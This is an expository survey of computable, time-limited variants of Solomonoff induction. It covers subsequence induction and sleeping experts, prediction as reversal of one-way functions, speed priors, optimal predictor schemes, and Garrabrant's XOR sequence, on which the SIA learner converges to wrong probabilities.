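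The derivation does not depend on the value 1/2. If the bits are pseudorandom with bias 2/3 and the mixture contains the constant 2/3 predictor, the average of M's probability and 2/3 replaces the midpoint in the argument, and M converges to 2/3.

### Patterns at only some of the positions

Now suppose the bits at odd positions are pseudorandom with bias 2/3, and every bit at an even position is 1. The right predictions then alternate between 2/3 and 1. Suppose also that the learner's list contains one predictor that is good at odd positions and another that is good at even positions, and that each outputs 1/2 at the other positions.

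An ordinary mixture of these two predictors gets the odd positions wrong forever. Over a pair of bits, the predictor that is good at odd positions loses 0.918 bits on average at the odd position and 1 bit at the even one. The other loses 1 bit at the odd position and nothing at the even one, so its relative weight grows by a factor of about 2^0.918 per pair, or about 2^18 after 20 pairs. The mixture ends up copying this second predictor everywhere, including its prediction of 1/2 at odd positions.

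*A simple explanation of incomplete models* illustrates this with a stage magician who uses one trick for odd coin flips and another for even ones, while ten friends of the spectator forecast the results. A friend who understands only the odd flips can't express ignorance about the even ones by answering 50:50, because 50:50 is itself a forecast, and sometimes a bad one. One remedy is to mix pairs of friends, with one friend in each pair forecasting the odd flips and the other the even ones. Ten friends make 100 such pairs, and with three kinds of flip there would be 1,000 triples.

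A list of all fast programs already contains these combinations, and for the alternating sequence that is enough. The program that outputs 2/3 at odd positions and 1 at even ones is short, and once it is on the list the mixture bound applies to it. Combination fails when no single fast program does well on the rest of the sequence. Let T be a predictor with starting weight w that does well at a set S of positions. Applied to the whole sequence and rearranged, the mixture bound becomes

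M's loss on S ≤ T's loss on S + log2(1/w) + (T's loss elsewhere − M's loss elsewhere).

The mixture runs many predictors and has more time than any of them, so it may do much better than T outside S. The term in brackets can then grow without limit, and the bound no longer guarantees anything about S.

The same difficulty arises for Solomonoff's original mixture, which has no time limit. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits may be anything, including bits that no program could generate. Solomonoff's theorem does not apply to all such sequences, because it assumes that a computable source produced the whole sequence. They proved that the mixture still converges to the right answer on the even bits, and on any other bits that a computable rule predicts correctly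 whenever it makes a prediction. The proof requires Solomonoff's rescaling of the probabilities. Without the rescaling, the probability of the correct even bit fails to converge to 1 on some of these sequences, because too much weight stays with programs that stop printing.

Their rule must also halt on every input, even when it makes no prediction. They suspected that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever, and they left open the case where the pattern is itself random, as with a coin of bias 2/3 at the odd positions.

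Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) worked out the speed of this convergence in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The error at a position is the probability given to the wrong bit. The sum of squared errors over the patterned positions is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially in the length k of a program for the pattern. The sum of the unsquared errors can be infinite, and for some patterns it reaches the order of log N/(log log N)² after N bits, for infinitely many N.

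The paper's main application is classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs and labels and only predicting the labels matters. Its example is sorting films into black-and-white and colour. The sorting rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films is enormously complicated, and an ordinary mixture has to predict the films as well as the labels. Its errors can sum to infinity even when the rule labels everything 0. If a mixture instead takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to labels, the sum of errors for a k-bit rule is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus a constant for a 100-bit rule. The proof is the familiar cancellation of ratios, with the inputs left out.

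### Subsequence induction

That solution requires choosing in advance which positions count. In Garrabrant's algorithm from *Subsequence Induction (draft)*, each predictor independently determines at each position whether that position counts. At position n, the learner does the following.

1. It computes all earlier bits of the environment, and from them the current weight of each predictor.
2. It runs the first n predictors on its list for A(n) steps each. A predictor that outputs a probability in that time is *awake* at position n. Any other predictor abstains.
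3. It outputs the weighted average of the awake predictors' probabilities.
4. When it has computed bit n, it multiplies the weight of each awake predictor by the probability which that predictor gave to the bit. It multiplies the weight of each abstaining predictor by the probability that the learner itself gave to the bit.

Step 4 treats an abstaining predictor as if it had agreed with the learner. This is consistent with step 3, which leaves abstaining predictors out, because adding more votes for 0.6 to an average of 0.6 doesn't change the average. A program that joins the list late counts as having abstained until then. A program that never halts always abstains, and this avoids the problem that Lattimore and his co-authors had with such rules, because the learner can tell at the deadline that the program has given no answer.

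Garrabrant assumes that the first program on the list answers immediately at every position, so at least one prediction is always available. If this program is the constant 1/2 predictor, the learner also never assigns probability zero to a bit that occurs.

The guarantee concerns any predictor T and the positions at which T is awake. On the first n of these positions, for every n, the product of the probabilities that the learner gave to the correct bits is at least a constant times the product of the probabilities that T gave to them. The constant can be T's starting weight w. In terms of log loss,

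learner's loss where T is awake ≤ T's loss where T is awake + log2(1/w).

To prove it, let W be the sum of all the weights, with W = 1 at the start, and let m be the probability that the learner gives to the bit that occurs. By step 3, m is the weighted average of the awake predictors' probabilities for that bit. Multiplying each awake predictor's weight by its own probability therefore multiplies their combined weight by m. Step 4 multiplies the weight of every abstaining predictor by m as well. So W as a whole shrinks by exactly the factor m, and after any number of bits

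W = (product of m where T is awake) × (product of m where T abstains).

T's own weight at that point is

w × (product of T's probabilities where T is awake) × (product of m where T abstains).

T's weight is one part of W, so it cannot be larger than W. Both expressions contain the product of m where T abstains. This product is positive, so dividing both by it gives the guarantee.

The table below compares the two methods on the alternating sequence. Each learner starts with equal weights on the constant 1/2 predictor, a predictor for odd positions and a predictor for even positions. The odd and even predictors output 1/2 outside their own positions in the ordinary mixture, but abstain there in subsequence induction. The entries are the probabilities each learner assigns to a 1.

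| Position | Ordinary mixture | Subsequence induction | Bit that occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.551 | 0.612 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.870 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.519 | 0.642 | |

At odd positions the ordinary mixture is already drifting back towards 1/2, while subsequence induction approaches 2/3.

The guarantee and the midpoint argument together prove that subsequence induction converges at both even and odd positions. At even positions the specialised predictor loses nothing, so the learner loses at most log2(3), or 1.585 bits, in total, and its probability of a 1 must approach 1. At odd positions the learner loses at most 1.585 bits more than the constant 2/3 predictor. If the learner's probability differed from 2/3 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, a predictor that averaged that probability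 with 2/3 would outperform the constant 2/3 predictor by an unlimited number of bits. That can't happen if the odd bits are pseudorandom for predictors that run as long as the learner and see all the earlier bits, so under that condition the learner's probability must approach 2/3.

The positions do not have to alternate either. They can be any set that a predictor can recognise within the time limit, and the choice may depend on earlier bits. Garrabrant stated in the draft, before he had written up a proof, that the guarantee implies convergence of this kind for coins with rational biases. He restricted the claim to rational biases because the predictors output rational numbers. An irrational bias such as 1/√2 needs only a small change, because a predictor that outputs the first n binary digits of the bias at position n loses at most a bounded amount more than one that outputs the exact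 value.

### Sleeping experts

A commenter on the draft pointed out that researchers in online learning already had this algorithm, which they call *sleeping experts* or *specialists*. *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues, is the standard treatment. In each round, an adversary chooses which experts are awake, what those experts predict and which bit occurs. The algorithm for log loss predicts with the weighted average of the awake experts' predictions. It then multiplies each awake expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the bit, divided by the probability the algorithm gave it, and leaves the sleeping experts' weights unchanged. Dividing all of Garrabrant's weights by m after every bit gives exactly these weights, and rescaling all the weights together doesn't change any prediction.

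The practical motive was text classification. Freund and colleagues describe a program that assigns news articles to categories such as politics or sport, with one expert for each of roughly 100,000 words. An expert makes a prediction only when its word appears in the article, so the program consults only a small fraction of the experts for each article.

Their theorem generalizes Garrabrant's guarantee by comparing the learner with any fixed weighting of the experts. Putting all the weight on one expert recovers the guarantee, but spreading the weight can give a tighter bound. On the alternating sequence, adding the separate guarantees for the odd and even predictors gives a bound of 2 × 1.585 = 3.17 bits on how much more the learner loses than the two predictors combined. Putting half the weight on each lowers this bound to 1.17 bits. After the six bits in the table, the learner has lost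 0.92 bits more than the two predictors combined.

Another commenter compared the learner to a prediction market in which each program bets against the market price on whichever bits it chooses, and gains or loses money accordingly. A program that abstains keeps its money out of the market. The guarantee then means that no program can make unlimited profits against the prices, which resembles the efficient market hypothesis.

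A predictor could also abstain without any special rule if it could compute the learner's prediction and repeat it. A time-limited predictor can't, because the learner takes longer to run than the predictor's time limit allows. Solomonoff's original mixture has a similar problem, since its programs can't compute the mixture's predictions. Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, compare it with a version in which programs may consult a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves use the device. Programs in this version can access the mixture's predictions, so an expert can sleep by copying them. Chiang and Wyeth argue that the ordinary mixture handles sleeping experts only in a weaker sense. They have not proved that it fails, although the failure that Lattimore and colleagues found without rescaling suggests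 that it does.

### What the proof needs from the feedback

Step 1 of subsequence induction requires immediate feedback, which Garrabrant called a very restrictive condition and which only his easiest setting guarantees.

If the bits come later, the learner computed m from older weights than the ones it now updates, so W no longer shrinks by exactly the factor m. The ratios in the mixture bound stop cancelling for the same reason.

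Suppose one predictor always gives probability 2/3 that the next bit is 1, and another always gives 1/3. They start with equal weights, and the learner must predict 50 bits before seeing any of them, so it outputs 1/2 each time. If all 50 bits are 1, the first predictor has given them a probability (4/3)^50 times as large as the learner's, or about 1.8 million times. With immediate feedback, the ratio could not exceed 2. Longer delays allow larger ratios, so no constant that depends only on the starting weights bounds the ratio for every delay.

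The midpoint argument also fails, because it uses the mixture bound to keep M's gain from falling without limit. Garrabrant hoped to use subsequence induction as a subroutine in an algorithm for slower environments, but all attempts to extend it had failed by the time he posted the draft.

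## Sequences produced by fast random programs

A predictor can't help a learner until the learner starts running it, which takes extremely long for long programs. About 2^L programs have length L. The learner in the first example runs about n² predictors at position n, so it doesn't reach most 100-bit programs until around position 2^50, about a million billion. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. If one of these programs predicts the sequence perfectly and no shorter program predicts it at all, the learner loses about 2^50 bits before it starts running that program. By comparison, the mixture bound adds only 100 bits for the program's low starting weight. The 2^50-bit loss doesn't grow with n, so it doesn't show up in statements about the limit.

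An efficient learner would have to find good predictors without trying every program. The natural test is to have it predict a sequence generated by a short, fast program that it doesn't know and that may use coin flips. The learner gets immediate feedback and has time to run the program, but must work out what the code is. In Garrabrant's set-up, the learner already has the environment's code but lacks the time to run it.

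### Prediction as reversal

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, define the task as follows. An unknown program, the source, has an s-bit description, may toss coins, and prints at least m bits within t steps. The learner knows s and t. At each position it sees the earlier bits and must estimate the probability of a 1 under the source, given those bits. An estimate is accurate if it is within ε of the true value. The learner succeeds if, for every such source, its estimate at a randomly chosen position is accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. (The full definition also covers symbols longer than one bit.)

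Predicting a source whose code is s bits long and runs in t steps is easy with unlimited time. Let Q be the distribution of a universal machine's output when it reads random bits and stops after somewhat more than t steps. The random bits begin with the source's code with probability about 2^(−s), so Q includes the source with that weight, and Solomonoff's theorem applies. For s = 1,000, the theorem implies that Q's predictions are off by 0.1 or more at less than a tenth of the first 350,000 positions on average.

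Predictions from Q are hard to compute. The learner has to pick a random program among those that print the observed bits, keep running it, and read the next bit. Finding such a program by trying random ones may take 2^s attempts, and many more if the source used random bits.

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested a way to avoid this search. Running a random program is easy, but prediction requires going from the output back to a random program that could have produced it. A *one-way function* is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse it on more than a negligible share of its outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. If no one-way functions exist, an efficient algorithm can usually go from output back to program, and can therefore predict most sequences that fast programs generate.

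The converse holds too. A programmer can turn any one-way function into a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from fair coin flips. An algorithm that could predict the string could also distinguish it from coin flips, so no polynomial-time algorithm can predict it. Efficient prediction of this kind is therefore possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Modern cryptography relies on the belief that one-way functions exist.

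Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) stated this equivalence exactly and proved it in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, which develops learning algorithms that work if one-way functions don't exist. Two years later, they wrote that Impagliazzo and Levin had given neither an exact statement nor a proof. (Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world with no one-way functions, where the problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to check, are still hard on average.) In Hirahara and Nanashima's version, a short program first writes the source program at random, and the learner has to succeed for most, but not necessarily all, of the sources that this could produce.

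### Splitting the past into blocks

The 2025 algorithm works for every source, but it needs a stronger assumption. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Without the time limit, this length is K(x), which no program can compute. Hirahara and Nanashima assume that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can always find a number between K(x) and K^t(x), allowing an error that grows only logarithmically. The assumption would hold if NP problems were easy on average. It also implies that one-way functions don't exist, so it is false if they do exist, as cryptographers believe.

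The earlier method takes time exponential in the *computational depth* of the observed bits. Depth is q − K, where 2^(−q) is the probability that a random program prints the bits within the time limit, and K is the length of the shortest program that prints them with no time limit. Bits are deep if they have short programs but only slow ones. Coin flips are shallow because even a slow program for them can't be much shorter than a list of the flips. A sequence from an s-bit source can have a depth of order s, so in the worst case the method takes 2^(O(s)) steps, no real improvement on trying every program.

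The new algorithm divides this long search into many short ones. To predict the next bit, the learner does the following.

1. It divides the observed bits into blocks of equal length, with the last block usually incomplete.
2. It supplies the complete blocks to the universal machine as *advice*, which programs can read but do not have to print.
3. It uses the reversal method to pick a random program that, given this advice, prints the incomplete block.
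4. It lets that program run on and reads the next bit.

The complete blocks already contain much of the information about the source, so programs that can read them need less information of their own.

Suppose s = 1,000, t = 2^30 and ε = δ = 0.1. Ignoring constant factors, the algorithm uses s/log2(t), or about 33, blocks of 30,000 bits each. The total depth of about 1,000 bits averages about 30 bits per block, and dividing the sequence into blocks adds about log2(t), or another 30 bits, to each. A search exponential in 60 bits takes about 2^60, or t², steps instead of 2^1000.

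The predictions are accurate for a similar reason. The learner's expected extra loss on each block is also about 60 bits, which averages 0.002 bits over 30,000 predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, an error of 0.1 adds at least 0.029 bits of expected loss, so errors that large can occur at no more than about 7 per cent of positions.

This calculation depends on a *chain rule*, under which the values of q for each block given the earlier blocks add up to little more than q for the whole sequence. The rule would fail if one-way functions existed. Suppose one block is the product of two large primes and the next block lists the primes. A program that contains the primes can print both blocks. But a fast program that has only the product apparently can't recover the primes, so describing the blocks one at a time counts almost the same information twice. Hirahara and Nanashima use their assumption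 to prove the chain rule with an error of order log t per block. A direct extension of earlier proofs gave a total error that grew with the square of the number of blocks, which was too large.

Some blocks can be much deeper than the average of 60 bits. To cover all but a fraction δ of the blocks, this version of the algorithm takes t^(O(1/δ)) steps. With δ = 0.1 and t = 2^30, that is about 2^300 steps, even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1.

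A second version removes δ from the exponent. After each block, the learner compares its loss on the block with an estimate of q from the proof of the chain rule, to identify the blocks on which the method worked. At least about three quarters of the blocks pass this test. The learner merges neighbouring blocks that passed and repeats the test on the new division, which has at most half as many blocks. After about log2(1/δ) rounds, all but a fraction δ of the original blocks have passed in some round. Because the round that will suit the current block can't be determined beforehand, the learner runs one predictor for each round and combines them in a mixture.

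This version runs in time polynomial in t but needs more data. The table compares the lengths required when s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Running time | Bits needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of fixed length | t^(O(1/δ)) | s/(ε²δ) | 10^6 |
| Merged blocks | polynomial in t | s/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10^14 |
| Lower limit for any learner | unlimited | s/ε² + s/δ | 1.1 × 10^5 |

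The version with fixed blocks also requires knowing m in advance. Its data requirement has the same form as the one in Solomonoff's theorem, so the time limit adds little to the amount of data it needs.

Neither version guarantees convergence. The probability 1 − δ is an average over positions and over the source's coin flips, so the learner may predict badly on an unlucky sequence, or at up to a tenth of the positions if δ = 0.1. The learner could lower ε and δ as more data arrived, making large errors rarer, but this might not eliminate them. The guarantee is still enough for many decisions. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), the first version of the paper, shows how to use the predictions to choose actions whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum at almost all positions.

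Hirahara and Nanashima also describe polynomial-time predictors that need no unproved assumption. If any efficient algorithm can estimate a source's true next-bit probabilities to any fixed accuracy at almost all positions, these predictors can too. Such an algorithm exists exactly when fast programs can compress each block of the sequence, given the earlier ones, almost as far as its randomness allows. The predictors also split the past into blocks, but they find a matching program by trial and error. The number of attempts is exponential in the block length, but it counts as a constant because the length depends only on ε. In the proof the length is 4/ε⁸, or 400 million bits for ε = 0.1. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the method may be too slow to be practical.

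### Bits from a secret seed

Suppose one-way functions exist and a source expands a secret 256-bit seed with a pseudorandom generator. A slow learner that knows the generator can test all 2^256 seeds. After 300 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about 2^(−44), so the learner almost certainly predicts every later bit correctly. The true probability of a 1, given the earlier bits, is then 0 or 1, so a fast learner that outputs 1/2 has an error of 1/2 at nearly every position and fails by Hirahara and Nanashima's definition.

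But no fast predictor can do appreciably better than predicting 1/2, so 1/2 is the right answer if a learner is judged against other fast predictors, as in Garrabrant's set-up. The two standards give the same answer for real coin flips but not for these bits. Even the predictors that don't rely on unproved assumptions have no guarantee here, because no efficient algorithm can estimate the true probabilities. The theorem does not imply that they output 1/2.

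With a fixed seed, the predictions of a time-limited mixture don't converge to 1/2 either. Around position n = 2^90, a predictor allowed n³ steps can run for 2^270 steps, enough to test every 256-bit seed. Once the mixture includes such a predictor, the mixture's probabilities move towards 0 and 1. Predicting 1/2 is still right for any stretch of the sequence that a person could observe.

The seeds have to grow for 1/2 to remain the right prediction. Suppose that in stage k the source tosses k new coins and stretches the results into k² bits. A slow learner needs to see only slightly more than k of these bits to predict the rest, so the share it can't predict shrinks towards zero. A polynomial-time predictor can try only a shrinking fraction of the 2^k possible seeds. If the generator is secure, such a predictor can't keep gaining a fixed amount per bit over the constant 1/2 predictor. By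 the weaker form of the midpoint argument, a polynomial-time mixture that contains the constant 1/2 predictor then departs from 1/2 less and less often, though it may never stop doing so.

### Speed priors

Speed priors reduce the weight of slow programs instead of excluding them, so nobody has to choose a time limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposed a variant in which a program of length L that takes T steps to print the observed bits has weight 2^(−L)/T. Doubling the running time therefore halves the program's weight, as does adding one bit to its length.

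If a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n³ steps, the variant's log loss on those bits is at most 100 + 3 log2(n) bits, or about 160 bits for a million predictions. On any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints, the variant's number of wrong guesses grows at most logarithmically with n. On a random source whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate, the variant's expected number of wrong guesses is at most order √(n log n) higher than that of a predictor that uses the source's true probabilities.

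Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length L and running time T a weight of about 2^(−2L)/T, so in effect it counts length twice. Filan and colleagues proved the same logarithmic bound for it on deterministic sequences, but their method gives no useful bound for random sources. On fair coin flips, the bound on its extra loss grows in proportion to the sequence length n. They suspect that the variant's guarantee for random sources doesn't hold for Schmidhuber's prior.

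These results don't depend on whether one-way functions exist, but no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior to within a small fixed percentage. If one could, a polynomial-time program could print the approximation's diagonal sequence, which would contradict the loss bounds. Filan and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior and a doubly exponential one for their own.

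For Schmidhuber's prior, the time falls to polynomial on any sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. But the bound contains a factor of 2^(2L) for a program of length L, or 2^200 for a 100-bit program, so the long search time remains as a constant. Like any other computationally slow learner, a speed prior computed in full soon predicts bits from a secret seed almost perfectly.

Filan and colleagues contrast speed priors with a method Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which does run in polynomial time. The user must fix a polynomial time limit in advance, and the method covers only sources whose probabilities for n-bit strings depend on about log n bits of the source's description. That many bits can distinguish only polynomially many programs, so the search is short.

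### Predictors with the lowest average error

Vanessa Kosoy's *optimal predictor schemes* apply to questions drawn at random from a known distribution. Roughly, a predictor is optimal if no other polynomial-time predictor has an average squared error lower by more than a negligible amount. To find one, a learner generates practice questions with their answers. With a budget of j, it tests the first j programs on j² practice questions each and uses the program with the lowest average squared error.

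To apply this to sequences, the learner runs random programs and uses the first bits of each output as the question and the next bit as the answer. Kosoy expected the resulting predictor to be optimal, on average, for each random source that runs in roughly polynomial time, but had not worked out the proof in detail.

A predictor that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 on bits from a secure generator with a random seed, and no efficient predictor can improve on that by more than a negligible amount. Answering differently from 1/2 raises the expected error by the square of the difference, apart from a negligible correction. An optimal predictor must therefore answer close to 1/2 on almost all such bits.

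A predictor can also have a low average error while failing completely on a source with a long description. A source with an L-bit description supplies only about 2^(−L) of the practice questions, so failing on it adds only about 2^(−L) to the average error. The learner's tests give little basis for preferring a program that handles this source until they can detect differences that small.

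## A sequence whose earlier bits depend on later ones

When bits can arrive late, an early bit of a sequence can depend on a computation that also determines a much later bit. The learner has to predict both bits long before it can check either. In 2015 Garrabrant built a sequence of such pairs on which a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction assigns the wrong probabilities. The right probability for the later bit of each pair is 1/3, but the learner switches between 4/9 and 5/9.

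### Sampling a program that fits

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of online posts, Garrabrant (2015) called the learner SIA, for "Solomonoff induction inspired approach". Unlike the predictors described so far, each of its programs takes no input and prints an endless string of bits rather than probabilities. A program may flip coins to choose its bits. Under the deadline rule from an earlier post in the series, a program's answer at position i is its i-th bit if it has printed i bits in time, and otherwise a fair coin flip. Each program runs only once for all positions, so its later answers can depend on its earlier ones.

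SIA receives the environment E, a time limit R for programs and a longer limit T for itself. It works as follows.

1. It draws a random program, choosing one of length L with probability proportional to 2^(−3L). It also draws a whole number g, where each further unit is half as likely. The program may take g·R(i) steps to reach its i-th bit.
2. At position N, it checks whether 4^n · R(N) · log R(N) · N is less than T(N), where n is the number of bits of E checked so far. If so, it runs E for one more step.
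3. If E prints a new bit in that step, SIA adds 1 to n. It then draws new programs, with new values of g, until it finds one whose answers match all n bits.
4. It outputs this program's answer at position N and moves on to N+1.

SIA's prediction is the probability that the bit it outputs in step 4 is a 1. The search in step 3 has the same effect as a mixture. A program passes the search with exactly the probability that its answers match the checked bits, so SIA selects each program with probability proportional to its starting weight times that matching probability. The random number g lets a program run slower than R by a constant factor, but the slower program gets a lower weight.

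The condition in step 2 keeps SIA within its time limit. Even a program that never prints anything matches n bits by coin flips with probability 2^(−n), so the search takes at most a constant times 2^n attempts on average, and the factor 4^n is more than enough to cover them. The condition also makes SIA check very few bits. With R(N) = N² and T(N) = N⁴, it has checked at most 8 bits by position 1,000,000, and it uses a program that fits those 8 to predict the millionth.

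### Why the design looked sound

Garrabrant and his colleagues had a reason to expect SIA to work. Suppose that the bits at some easily recognised set of positions S behave like flips of a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time, and that a program gives them a different probability of being 1. We can change the program to flip such a coin at positions in S and answer as before elsewhere. The new program is slightly longer, but it is more likely to match the bits in S. This advantage grows without limit as the number of bits in S increases, so it should eventually outweigh the extra length.

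The argument is most plausible when every bit outside S is 0, because then only the bits in S are hard to predict. A commenter doubted even this case, because although each faulty program would eventually lose to its corrected version, a different faulty program might be in the lead at each stage.

In his reply, Garrabrant explains the 3 in 2^(−3L). Suppose longer and longer faulty programs keep overtaking the coin of bias 1/3. To make up for its low starting weight, a program of length L needs an advantage of about 3L bits over the coin. Now take a single program that picks another program at random, choosing a given program of length L with probability about 2^(−L), and runs it. This program loses at most about L bits more than the one of length L, so it is still about 2L bits ahead of the coin. This lead grows with L, which is impossible if the bits in S are pseudorandom. With starting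 weights of 2^(−L), the advantage and the loss would cancel, and there would be no contradiction. Garrabrant had not written up the full proof and did not think passing such an easy test was impressive.

The argument breaks down when the bits outside S are hard to predict too. SIA keeps a program only if all its answers are right, and the probability of that is

P(right outside S) × P(right on S, given right outside S).

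Replacing the answers on S with independent coin flips makes the program more likely to be right on S taken alone. The replacement can still lower the second factor if the old answers on S were correlated with the program's answers elsewhere.

### The XOR sequence

In July 2015 Garrabrant, in another post of *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015), gave a concrete sequence on which this happens. Let f be a function with values 0 and 1. For large n, a program can compute f(n) in 2^n steps, but no faster program can predict it consistently better than a coin that lands on 1 with probability 1/3. The environment is

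E(2k) = f(2k)

E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k)

where the XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. For k ≥ 1 the number 10^k is even, so E(10^k) is simply f(10^k). The bit at position 2k+1 therefore depends on the bit at position 10^k, which comes far later. Programs have k² steps at position k.

If k = 3 and the running times hold even for small numbers, then E(7) is f(7) XOR f(1000), and E(1000) is f(1000). At position 7 a program has 49 steps, too few to compute f(7), which takes 128. It can do no better than treat E(7) as the XOR of two independent flips, which differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

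At position 1000 a program can run for a million steps. That is easily enough to compute f(7), but computing f(1000) would take 2^1000 steps. f(7) alone gives no information about f(1000). f(7) and E(7) together would determine f(1000), but no program can compute E(7) without first computing f(1000). The right probability for a 1 at position 1000 is therefore 1/3.

The programs that survive SIA's checks instead base their later answers on their earlier ones. Suppose f(7) turns out to be 0. Then E(7) and E(1000) are equal, so a program that gives different answers at the two positions must be wrong at one of them, and SIA will discard it once it has checked both. A program that repeats its answer from position 7 is either right at both positions or wrong at both. If f(7) is 1, the two bits differ, so a program avoids a guaranteed error by reversing its earlier answer.

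Once SIA has checked enough pairs of this kind, nearly all the programs it draws repeat or reverse their earlier answers, even on pairs it has not checked. They answer 1 at position 2k+1 with probability 4/9, so at position 10^k they answer 1 with probability 4/9 if f(2k+1) is 0, and 5/9 if it is 1. Since f(2k+1) is 1 a third of the time, SIA's probability of a 1 at position 10^k averages 13/27, or about 0.48.

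A different answer at position 2k+1 would not solve the problem. If a program answers 1 there with probability q, its copied answer at 10^k is correct only if q is 1/3 when f(2k+1) is 0 and 2/3 when f(2k+1) is 1. The program has to choose q before it can compute f(2k+1). Once it has computed f(2k+1), it should revise its earlier answer, but it can only change the later one.

### What copying gains and costs

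Copying reduces the average log loss by 0.918 bits per pair, which is the incentive to copy. A program that gives each bit its correct probability independently loses on average 0.991 bits at position 2k+1 and 0.918 bits at position 10^k. For a program that copies, the second answer is right whenever the first one is, so it loses on average only 0.991 bits on the whole pair.

SIA's own predictions score differently because SIA predicts the bit at position 10^k without having checked the bit at 2k+1. A prediction that switches between 4/9 and 5/9 in this way loses an average of 0.991 bits at position 10^k, compared with 0.918 for a constant prediction of 1/3.

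| How the programs answer at 10^k | Loss per pair when SIA checks the program | Loss per pair of the predictions SIA makes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1 with probability 1/3 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| By copying or reversing the answer at 2k+1 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

Copying improves a program's record by 0.92 bits per pair but makes SIA's predictions worse by 0.07 bits per pair. Each checked pair multiplies the relative weight of the copying programs by about 1.9, so the relative weight of the programs that answer 1/3 at every power of 10 tends to zero.

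With immediate feedback, the two columns would agree. The learner would see E(2k+1) before predicting E(10^k), and only the programs whose first answer was right would remain. Copying would then give the correct bit every time. The mixture bound depends on this order of events. No learner can achieve it here, because E(2k+1) takes at least as long to compute as the bit it would help to predict.

The failure takes an absurdly long time to appear. SIA runs E for at most one step per position and checks its bits in order. The fifth bit depends on f(100), so SIA can't check it until about position 2^100, or 10^30. If the instructions for copying add 100 bits to a program, they lower its starting weight by a factor of 2^300, and SIA has to check about 327 pairs before copying has paid for itself. The last of these pairs ends at position 10^327, and the bits that E must print before it include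 some that take more than 2^(10^(10^326)) steps to compute. Garrabrant's claim is about limits, and convergence to 1/3 would have taken just as unrealistic a time. (One detail of the example needs a small correction. Garrabrant sets R(k) = k² and T(k) = k³, but with these limits the condition in step 2 fails at every position after the first. A longer limit for SIA, such as k⁴, avoids this.)

### Demski's objection to the first version

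The XOR sequence was Garrabrant's second attempt at an example. The June post had used statements about the first digits of enormous numbers, which should each get a probability of about 0.301. Three statements matter here:

- *a*: a certain enormous number begins with a 1.
- *b*: another, far larger number begins with a 1.
- *c*: *a* and *b* are both true or both false.

If *a* and *b* are treated as independent, they agree with probability 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579, so *c* should get that probability. SIA has to answer *a* and *c* early. By the time it reaches *b*, it can compute whether *a* is true, but not whether *b* is. Garrabrant argued that if *a* is true, the surviving programs will answer *b* the same way they answered *c*, and so give *b* a probability of 0.579 when it should be 0.301.

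In the comments, Abram Demski, who worked with Garrabrant on these problems, pointed out a gap in the example. The argument assumes that programs with the correct answer to *a* output "true" for *c* with probability 0.579. But a program can use its answer to *a* when it reaches *c*. If that answer was "true", it does better to output "true" for *c* with probability 0.301, because *c* is then true only if *b* is. If the answer was "false", the probability should be 0.699. This program loses 1.77 bits on average over the three statements, compared with 1.86 for a program that doesn't use its answer to *a*.

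SIA then assigns *b* the correct probability. If *a* turns out to be true, SIA discards the programs that had labeled it false. The remaining programs labeled *c* true with probability 0.301, and they copy that answer to *b*.

Garrabrant conceded that the assumption was false but thought the example still counted against SIA. He thought the error would appear in the prediction of *c* instead, and that statements like *c* form a pseudorandom sequence just as statements like *b* do. But on Demski's account of the programs, it is hard to find an error there either. SIA has not yet checked *a* when it predicts *c*, so it averages over programs with both answers to *a*. This gives 0.301 × 0.301 + 0.699 × 0.699, which is the correct 0.579.

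The repair was to stop asking about *a*. If the sequence contains only statements like *b* and *c*, no check ever tests what a program assumed about *a* when it answered *c*. A program that later computes *a* and copies loses only 0.98 bits on *b* and *c* together, while one that answers them independently loses 1.86. Demski agreed that this version works. The surviving programs give *b* a probability of 0.579 when *a* is true and 0.421 when *a* is false, as if the first digits of the two numbers were correlated. (Demski wrote that these would average out to the correct probability, but his figures give about 0.47.)

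The XOR sequence has the same structure as the repaired example. The value f(2k+1) corresponds to *a*, and E never prints it by itself. This is why Garrabrant defines the odd and even positions differently.

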